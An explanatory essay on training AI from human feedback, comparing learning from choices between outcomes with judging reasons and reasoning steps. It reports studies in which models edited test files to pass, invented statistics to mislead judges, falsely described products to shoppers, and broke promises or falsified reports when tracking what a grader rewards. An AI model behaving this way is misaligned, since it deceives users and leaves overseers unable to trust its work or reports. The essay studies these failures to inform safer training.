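# Should AI systems learn from human preferences over outcomes or over reasons?

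## The kinds of human feedback and what each one judges

Human feedback is any judgement by people that a developer uses to change how an AI system behaves. In the most familiar kind, a person marks the better of two answers, and the developer trains the system to give more answers like it. People can also judge the separate steps of a system's reasoning, write criticism, grade an answer against a list of criteria, or explain their preferences. A choice between answers judges the outcome, while the other kinds of feedback address, to varying degrees, how the system reached it and what reasons support it. Developers have to decide which kinds to rely on, because two systems can give identical advice for different reasons and then give different advice when circumstances change.

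### From raw text to human judgements

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns from text alone. In this stage, called pre-training, the developer trains it on an enormous body of writing to predict how a passage continues. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the standard example of "Once upon a", which most likely continues with "time". But the most likely continuation may be undesirable. Caputo notes that if someone asks for a recipe for anthrax, the most probable reply may be the recipe itself.

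Developers therefore train the model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main techniques for doing this. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

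The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure for learning from human preferences. The model first learns to imitate good answers, then writes several answers to the same request, which people compare or rank. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparing answers spares people from having to write a perfect one themselves. The developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the original model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty if the model drifts too far from its starting point.

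According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the reward model supplies the reward in place of a person, so that the developer needs human judgements only occasionally. The drawback is that the system trains against a prediction of human judgement. If the people who compared the answers didn't record their reasons, the reward model has to infer them from what the winning answers have in common.

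Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning wrongly answers "sugar cube" and then gives a fluent, confident justification (the reasons a person or a model offers for an answer or a choice). A model with written reasoning considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly settling on the coffee bean. Its reasoning is poor, though. It includes the claim that the pencil and the candle fit well because being up high and being drowned do not matter to them, which makes no sense as an argument.

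### Two replies with the same advice

Suppose a user notices a small error in a colleague's expense claim and asks a chatbot whether to report it. Two possible replies both advise talking to the colleague first, but for different reasons. The fairness reply says that the error may be an honest mistake and it's only fair to let the colleague correct it. The popularity reply says that reporting it might make the user unpopular at work.

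In this user's case, a quiet word with the colleague is both the fair choice and the popular one. If everybody in the office disliked the colleague, a quiet word would still be fairer, but a report would win the user friends. A system that had learned to recommend the quiet word because it was popular would then recommend the report, and nobody could have predicted that from its original recommendation alone.

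The replies disagree about what philosophers call normative reasons. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) takes its definition from the philosophical literature: a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of a course of action. The colleague's possible innocence is such a fact. The user's standing at work may be one too, though it is a worse guide to what colleagues owe each other. Caputo's comparison with courts shows why the difference matters in practice. A judge who decides a case also gives reasons, and later judges use them when they treat the case as a precedent. If they had only the ruling, they would have to work out for themselves which of the case's many facts had mattered.

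### What "outcome" can mean

In research on AI training, "outcome" most often means the final answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) distinguishes outcome feedback, which judges the final result, from process feedback, which judges each step in a chain of thought. Outcome feedback can come from a person or an automatic check, and it ignores the reasoning that led to the answer. If the final answer in the expense case is "talk to the colleague first", both replies get the same mark under outcome feedback.

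Final answers can sometimes carry information about reasoning, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out when they do. In mathematics, the validity of the intermediate steps often nearly determines whether the final answer is correct, so training on final results alone can also lead a model to track whether its steps are sound. This effect may not appear when steps and results are only loosely connected. The connection is extremely loose in the expense case, where good and poor reasons lead to identically worded advice.

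An outcome can also be what happens after somebody acts on the answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed how far this can diverge from approval of the answer itself. The researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers played by a larger language model. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could not see the full product details. The researchers scored the benefit to the shopper as −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. A suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When they trained a chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while benefit fell and eventually became negative. One chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Showing the rater a simulated result of the purchase before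 asking for a rating greatly narrowed the gap between satisfaction and benefit. The researchers also ran a study with human participants, in which the chatbots trained on simulated results did better on both measures.

Feedback on the results of the two replies could come only after the user had spoken to the colleague. The replies would probably still tie, unless a user worried about popularity handled the conversation worse.

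In moral questions, "outcome" has another meaning. It is a verdict, such as whether or not to report something. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, define a verdict as the outcome an AI system selects when it takes a decisive action. They tested models in three simulated dilemmas, including one about whether to stop a chemical leak against instructions to wait for legal review, and found that rewording the situation changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. A verdict that a person approved under one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the model's verdict under another.

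Moral dilemmas often have no answer key either. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test built from 1,000 moral scenarios, assumes that such dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. It grades reasoning with a rubric of separate criteria that experts wrote for each scenario. As a check, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference, so the rubrics did not simply reward one side. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises most tests of moral ability for checking whether a model predicts the expected verdict and neglecting how it reasons.

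### What "learning from reasons" can mean

People who want AI systems to learn from reasons may be asking for very different things. One proposal is that people judge the model's reasoning by reading its steps, or its stated justification, and marking what is sound. OpenAI recommends this, saying it trains a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans", though that means only that the people labelling the steps approved of them. In the expense case, these labellers would approve the step about fairness and might mark down the step about popularity.

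In another kind of feedback, people choose between answers and write down their own reasons for the choice, without judging the model's reasoning. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Preferences* that a choice alone doesn't show which principle is behind it. In their example, a user makes a request in nonsense words, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies ask for clarification, and the person comparing them preferred the longer one. A developer who saw only the choice might conclude that the person likes detail. But the person wrote that the shorter reply sounded snarky and that its request to rephrase "in English" seemed dismissive.

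A developer may also teach a model the reasons behind a norm, without asking anyone to judge or compare anything at that moment. Anthropic does this with a constitution, a document of principles in ordinary language that it trains its Claude models to follow. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they try to explain any rule they want the model to follow, hoping that it will understand and ideally agree. An Anthropic experiment gives some evidence that explanations matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests that tempted a model into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on examples in which an assistant resisted such temptations cut the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values more often, the rate fell to about 3%. The result concerns justifications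 taught through explanations to the user, since the researchers had switched off the model's separate written reasoning.

The table sets out what each kind of feedback would leave on file about the two replies.

| Kind of feedback | What someone judges or writes | What it records in the expense case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback on the answer | The advice alone | A tie |
| Outcome feedback on the result | What happened after the user acted | A tie, if the conversation goes the same way |
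| Comparison of the full replies | Which reply is better overall | A win for one reply, without the ground |
| Process feedback | Each step towards the advice | Approval of the fairness step; a lower mark for the popularity step |
| Critique | What is wrong with a reply, and why | "This treats the colleague only as a threat to the user's reputation" |
| Rubric | Separate criteria, such as "considers that the error may be innocent" | A pass for the fairness reply, a fail for the popularity reply |
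| People's own reasons | Why the person prefers one reply | "I would want a chance to explain, so I chose the fair one" |
| Teaching the reasons for a norm | Why people deserve a hearing before a report | Nothing about either reply; the lesson comes beforehand |

In the row on full replies, people's choices can reflect reasons, because people who compare answers usually read everything on the screen, including any explanation. A reward model may then learn to favour answers that mention fairness. But the record contains only the winner, so it does not show whether fairness, tone or length decided the choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a simple comparison may also hide how strongly the person felt. If the popularity motive appeared only in written reasoning that the person never saw, the comparison could not reflect it at all.

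### What people endorse

All of these records are evidence of what people endorse. That can mean what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would stand by on reflection, and these don't always match.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares people's choices with their written statements. The 267 US adults in their analysis chose between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of that person's later ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the written instructions. Ellis and Huang attribute most of this gap to the difficulty of putting a preference into words. They also treat the later choices as the correct answer, so their experiment can show that people describe their choices imperfectly, but not whether people would stand by either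 the choice or the description.

People need time, information, or both to decide whether they stand by a choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that people may later regret what satisfied them in the moment, and it measures endorsement by the preferences a person ends up with. That measure alone is too lenient, because a persuasive chatbot could change someone's preferences until they approved of what it had done. A stricter standard, reflective endorsement, requires that a person still approve of a choice after informed consideration of their reasons for making it. This is the fairest standard for comparing kinds of feedback, but it is hard to apply. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people in unfamiliar situations rarely have a fully formed preference and instead form one by reflecting, so a question meant to measure the preference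 may help create it.

The user with the expense claim could give three different judgments. They might pick the popularity reply because it addresses their worry. If asked what they want from a chatbot, they might say honest advice about the right thing to do. A month later, after learning that the colleague mistyped a figure, they might be glad they had the conversation and a little ashamed of why they had it.

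Which feedback comes closest to reflective endorsement depends on several disputed points. People may not know why they prefer something, and the reasons they give could then mislead a model more than their choices alone would. When they judge a model's moral reasoning, they may mostly be judging its conclusion, since *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers' trust followed their agreement with the verdict more closely than their detection of errors. The reasons a model states may also not be the ones it acts on. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some gave moral justifications that did not match the actions they chose. A reason taught in one setting may or may not guide what a model does in a setting its developer never imagined. People with different moral outlooks may agree more easily that the user should talk to the colleague than on why, or the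 reverse.

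## The case for learning from choices between outcomes

When somebody picks the better of two answers, the developer learns which answer the person preferred but not why. Advocates of learning from choices think this is usually enough, given many choices. People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced or explained, and a choice takes only seconds. The main objection is that people with different reasons can make the same choices, so a model may learn a reason that nobody intended.

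### Turning choices into scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up on simulated robots and video games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a system attempting a task. They marked the better clip, declared a tie, or said that they couldn't compare the two. The reward model and the system trained at the same time, and people compared clips of the system's new attempts. With language models, people compare written answers, though developers can also apply the method to single steps of reasoning.

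The reward model gives each answer a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. The chance that A wins rises towards 100% as its score lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates how likely each player is to win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

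Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B to the same request, and 70 prefer A. The formula gives 0.7 when the gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so that gap fits the choices best. Scores of 100.85 and 100 fit as well as scores of 0.85 and 0, so we can tell from the scores that A beat B, but not whether either answer was good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a request changes neither the predicted choices nor the ideal model that training aims for. The gap would also be the same whether everybody leaned slightly towards A, or 70 people were sure of A and 30 sure of B.

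When the language model trains against these scores, a number β sets how heavily the penalty for drifting from the starting model counts against a high score. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the example, this multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.85/β). If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 1, the trained model writes A 70% of the time, matching the share of people who preferred A when they compared the answers. If β is 0.1 instead, it writes A nearly 5,000 times for every B. A small β can therefore turn a moderate majority among people into near-certainty in the model.

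The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on behaviour similar to what people compared. In one test with simulated choices, Christiano and colleagues collected all the choices at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the system trains.

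### What the choices leave open

Suppose the request in the example was for an opinion on a business plan. Answer A was short and frank about a weak sales forecast, and answer B was long and flattering. The 70 people who chose A may have liked its brevity or its honesty. A reward model could fit their choices perfectly by rewarding either quality, as the table shows.

| Answer | Score from a reward model that learned brevity | Score from a reward model that learned honesty |
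|---|---|---|
| A: short and frank | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B: long and flattering | 0 | 0 |
| C: long and frank | 0 | 0.85 |
| D: short and flattering | 0.85 | 0 |

Both reward models score A 0.85 higher than B, so both predict the 70% majority. They disagree about a new pair, C and D. The brevity model predicts that only 30% of people will prefer the long, frank answer, while the honesty model predicts 70%. A third reward model that split the credit evenly between brevity and honesty would predict a tie. The original choices don't show which of the three is right. Philosophers would say that the choices underdetermine the reasons behind them, meaning that more than one set of reasons would explain them equally well.

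Real requests usually involve more than two considerations. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks a chatbot why. A good reply should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety, but people rank these principles differently. Somebody who picks a reply that gently recommends a doctor may care most about the referral or about the gentle tone. Buyl and colleagues point out that the choice alone hides how the person balanced the principles and gives little guidance on judging other wordings.

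One reply is to collect choices that reveal more. When people compare C with D, they have to choose between brevity and honesty, and enough choices like that will show which matters more to them. Christiano and colleagues partly automated the search for such pairs. They trained several reward models on different samples of the choices, then asked people about the pairs for which the models' predictions varied most. In some tasks, though, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

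Large collections of choices carry some information about priorities. Buyl and colleagues used two public datasets of choices to estimate how the people choosing ranked competing principles. They found that a reward model trained on the choices could closely match that ranking, but that a language model trained using the reward model might not.

More choices help only if they include pairs in which the possible reasons for choosing favor different answers. If every frank answer in a dataset is also short, a million more choices of the same kind won't separate honesty from brevity. A developer can look for pairs that do, but only if they already suspect that the dataset mixes up the two, or have reward models that happen to score such pairs differently.

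### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a model on choices without building a reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, inverts the solution above. If the ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then developers can calculate r from the starting and final probabilities. It is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the final probability to the starting one, plus an amount that is the same for every answer to the request. The preference formula uses only the difference between two scores, so that amount cancels out.

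The developer can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the formula and train the model directly on the choices. Training raises the probability of winning answers and lowers that of losing ones, with the largest changes for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as more stable and much less complex to implement than the usual procedure. The method does not separate brevity from honesty, because it starts from the same choices and formula.

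For mathematics and code, a developer can also do without human choices and reward any answer that passes an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It avoids the inconsistency of human judges, but a passed check, like a human choice, reveals little about how the model reached its answer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies two models that the research organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding problems. Training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, with no feedback on how the models reached it, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

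### Why advocates trust choices

Reinforcement learning needs a measure of success, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute this partly to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want. People can use that understanding to choose between outcomes without having to put it into words.

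In the best-known demonstration, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 human choices that took less than an hour to make. They weren't sure how anyone would write a formula for a good backflip, and people find it hard to demonstrate movements for a body so unlike their own. But people could easily tell which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

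Nobody told the robot how to move its joints, either, so it could discover any technique that produced a good flip. Advocates value this freedom because people often judge results better than methods. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. If people had to approve every step, they would tend to approve the steps they understood, and a system trained on their approval might never find a method better than theirs. The risk grows as systems begin to outperform the people who judge them. The same freedom allowed Redwood's models to edit their tests, but an advocate would say the remedy is a test the model can't tamper with, rather than a list of approved ways to write code.

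Choices are also cheap to collect. Contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues typically took 3 to 5 seconds over each one, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 choices took about five hours of work, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. People can also agree on which answer is better without agreeing on why.

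The results carried over to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a series of models on examples of good answers and then on people's rankings of the models' answers. People preferred the answers of the version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model had learned better what people wanted from an answer, but because its training combined examples with rankings, the improvement can't be attributed to the rankings alone.

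People's judgements can be a better guide than an official score. In the racing game Enduro, a system that tries actions at random rarely passes other cars, so it has few successes to learn from. Christiano and colleagues found that people favoured any progress towards passing a car, and that a system trained on their choices outperformed one trained by a standard method on the game's own score. People's choices worked badly in the game Q\*bert, where the system never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suspected that the short clips that people compared were confusing and hard to evaluate. The case for learning from choices depends on people being able to see whether the result is good.

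### Good results and good decisions

Developers who use the preference formula usually assume that people comparing sequences of actions favour the one that collects more reward in the part they see. But people may judge which sequence shows better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was a poor decision even if it won. A developer who mistakes one kind of judgement for the other will fit the wrong scores.

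One study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tested this with a delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. On a short stretch of road, a detour to a coin can earn more points than a move towards the destination, even though it is the worse decision. People trained to judge by the points collected, or by the quality of the decisions, made choices that fitted the rule they had learned much better than an untrained group's choices did.

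Changing only the question had a smaller effect. When the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people's choices matched the points collected more closely. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no statistically significant shift towards decision quality. Only nine people answered each version of the question. Even so, scores fitted to the answers to either reworded question led to near-optimal driving more often than scores fitted to the answers to the neutral one.

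An advocate can argue that this fault is fixable, since developers can train the people who make the choices, word the questions carefully or use a different formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that the difference largely disappears when a chatbot gives a single answer, because there is no sequence of actions to add up. It would matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

The experiment also makes it harder to separate choosing outcomes from judging reasons. Someone who picks the path with better decisions has assessed the driver's judgement, although the developer records only which path they picked. A recorded choice may depend on the question, and perhaps its timing, as well as on the answers.

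### Training on approval when people can't check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) raised the more serious worry that a model may learn to win approval without getting better at the task. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and argue for each answer, and to write short programs. For the stories, they used two reward models built from human judgements. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for the simple checks people make. They then gave human judges three minutes for each story question and ten minutes for each program.

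The judges approved more of the answers given after training, but the answers' accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one story reward model, from 47% to 70% with the other, and from 30% to 48% for programs. Some wrong story answers included invented statistics that convinced the judges. The faulty programs became more tangled and harder to read, but they often passed every test the judges wrote.

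Later work cast doubt on part of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories off so early that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge the argument by little except how persuasive it sounded.

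Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a response from the original team, Wen and colleagues, who defend their set-up as realistic. They say that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. In the same version, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if cut-off text explained most of the effect on programs,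 so the critique casts less doubt on that result than on the one for stories.

The two sets of results are consistent if what matters is whether the judge can check the answer. A judge without the story can reward answers only for seeming plausible. The shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings failed in a similar way.

This limits what can be learned from people's choices, but it is a poor argument for judging reasons instead. The story answers already came with reasons, and the judges found many of the bad ones convincing. Judging outcomes more accurately helped in the original study. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

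### Models that aim at the grader

Even accurate judgements of outcomes don't show why a model produces them. Højmark and colleagues examined one possible reason, which they call reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards and does that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend. This is a harder version of the problem with brevity and honesty. Developers can add a long, frank answer to the comparisons, but they can't add a training example in which doing what the grader rewards gets a low score.

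The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task, which it could finish only by breaking that promise.

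The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

The researchers also tried the method on harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the models' choices changed comparatively little. The late version had therefore become more responsive specifically to the grader, not to everything it read in the documents.

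A developer who had seen only the 9% figure would have thought the late version more honest than the early one. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, so it might not last if the grader were absent or rewarded something else. The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

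Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause, but they did not compare it with training on process feedback. Their explanation, that tracking the grader reliably earns reward under almost any scoring rule, would also apply to a rule for scoring reasons. A model could learn to write the reasoning a grader likes as readily as the answer it likes.

In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Reading their reasoning would have exposed much of this behaviour, but not all of it.

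## The case for judging each step of the reasoning

Advocates of process feedback say that judging each step produces better reasoners, because marking the first wrong step gives a developer more information than marking the whole solution wrong. They also say it is safer, because a system rewarded for steps that people understand has less to gain from using strategies that people can't follow. Experiments in mathematics have produced mixed evidence that step feedback improves reasoning, and one of the best-known reasoning models learned from feedback on final answers alone. The safety claim has been tested only in small experiments, but it would matter even if step feedback produced slightly worse answers.

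### Scoring answers and scoring steps

An outcome-trained reward model learns from solutions marked only for whether the final answer is right, while a step-trained reward model learns from solutions in which somebody has marked the individual steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), both kinds of model score a solution after every step. The outcome-trained model estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, and the step-trained model estimates the chance that every step so far is correct.

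The difference is visible when two errors cancel out. Suppose a child buys four £3 pens with a £20 note, so the change is £8. A model might reach that answer through the steps below, which are shown with invented scores.

| Step | Correct? | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| The change is £20 minus the price of the pens | Yes | 0.99 |
| 4 × £3 = £14 | No, it is £12 | 0.05 |
| £20 − £14 = £8 | No, it is £6 | 0.10 |

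A check of the final answer gives this solution full marks. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Here that gives 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.005. A sound solution whose steps scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would get 0.94.

One bad step is enough to spoil an argument, so the chance that the whole argument is correct is the product of the chances for each step. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each 99% likely to be correct. On average 99 of the steps will be right, but the chance that all of them are is only about 37%. A developer who rewarded the average correctness of the steps would end up with long arguments that are mostly correct but still invalid.

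Real models sometimes reach right answers by wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues give an example, deliberately chosen to be bad, from a model trained on final answers. The model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but still arrived at the right answer, 12.

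### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. Models have improved enormously since, so the error rates are now of historical interest, but the comparison between methods still matters.

One version of the model saw five worked examples, wrote many solutions and then trained on those that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The researchers count imitation as a process-based method, although nobody judged the model's own steps. Without reward models, the first version got 23.5% of the final answers wrong and the second got 22.3%. Selecting solutions by their final answers did almost as well as imitation, and it needed only the correct number for each problem instead of a written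 solution.

The models differed more in their reasoning. The researchers asked people to mark the first step in each solution with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. They trained a reward model on 1,560 marked solutions, then used it to pick good steps for the language model to learn from. Of the language model's correct answers, 3.8% rested on at least one wrong step, compared with 12.4% for the best model trained on answers alone.

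Both figures are uncertain because the people marking the solutions often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if two raters had to agree on a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough. The range for the step-based method was 0.5% to 7.1%, so the two ranges overlap. The step-based model was also first trained to imitate human solutions. When the researchers gave another model the same start, trained it on final answers and used an outcome-trained reward model to choose among its solutions, the reasoning error rate was 3.7%. The human step labels may therefore have contributed less than the difference between the two original figures suggests.

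A more surprising result supports the same conclusion. The outcome-trained reward model's predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on, which marked whether the final answer was right, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the version that had never imitated full solutions, that version's reasoning error rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

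Mathematics may be a special case, because its answers depend so closely on its steps. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result the developer measures. For instance, manipulating users may raise their reported satisfaction.

### More labels and harder problems

OpenAI based its recommendation of process feedback on the study by Lightman and colleagues, who used harder problems and far more human judgement. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, all written by a model built from GPT-4. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mainly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by the current reward model, which must have misjudged at least one step in each.

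To test the reward models, the researchers had the language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, then took the solution each reward model rated highest. The step-trained model's choice had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained model and 69.6% for simply taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

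This comparison was uneven because the two reward models had trained on different solutions, and the outcome-trained one had about ten times as many. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model trained on the same solutions, with the large step-trained model providing the labels instead of human judges. Reward models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every quantity of data tested.

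Part of the advantage came from solutions like the one about the pens, which an answer check wrongly marks as good. When the large model judged whether each solution as a whole was correct, outcome training improved but still lost to step labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the rest to credit assignment, the problem of working out which step went wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another attempt failed helps little, while a step label shows where the error is. In their data, a small number of step labels also did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which they think explains why the earlier study found so little difference in final answers.

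Lightman and colleagues argued that, at least in mathematics, step feedback is a safer method that also improves performance, although developers often expect safer methods to reduce it. But they used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* did use step scores for training, which made a model more accurate on grade-school problems but less accurate on the harder set that Lightman and colleagues had used. The results also depended heavily on how the step scores were combined into a single reward. A reward model that judges existing solutions well can still be a poor target for training, because the model being trained may find steps that score well but aren't good.

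### Step labels without people

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels, so many produce step labels automatically. They take a solution up to a certain step, have a model finish it several times and count how many of the continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step gets a score of 0.75.

That score measures how useful the step was to the model that continued from it, which can differ from whether the step was sound. After writing that 4 × £3 = £14, a model might correct the mistake in six of eight continuations and give the right change, so the false step would score 0.75. A valid first step in a long and difficult method might lead to the right answer in only one of eight continuations and score 0.125.

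*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* makes this criticism and reports how well reward models find the first wrong step in a solution. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.5 out of 100 after training on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, and 28.9 after training on a well-known set of automatic labels. The two sets probably differ in other ways too, so the labelling method can't explain the whole gap. Automatic labels do much better when combined with a stronger model's judgement, and one large reward model trained on both scored 78.3.

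In the same study, the researchers also trained a model to judge steps without telling it which steps were wrong. They asked it to write out its checks, label each step and then say whether the solution as a whole was correct, and they based the reward only on that final verdict. After training on 3,200 solutions, its score for finding errors rose from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than that of any other trained reward model in the comparison.

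The method worked less well on tasks for AI agents, which use tools over several turns. On these tasks, the share of first errors that the same model located rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, leaving no bad step to find. One weaker model also learned a shortcut in mathematics. Its verdicts on whole solutions kept improving while its checks of the steps got worse.

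### When answers are enough to learn about steps

These experiments leave open whether outcome feedback is inherently less informative than step feedback, or whether developers have just made poor use of it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome feedback is nearly as informative under certain conditions.

They consider a task with H steps, each of which earns some reward. A developer with process feedback sees every step's reward, while a developer with outcome feedback sees only the total. The second developer can still look for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. The theorem limits how wrong that rule can be about the average total reward of a new model. Up to a constant, the error is at most

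H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of recorded solutions, K is the number of candidate rules and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the records cover what the new model does. It is the largest factor by which the new model is more likely than the old one to reach some situation and take a particular step there.

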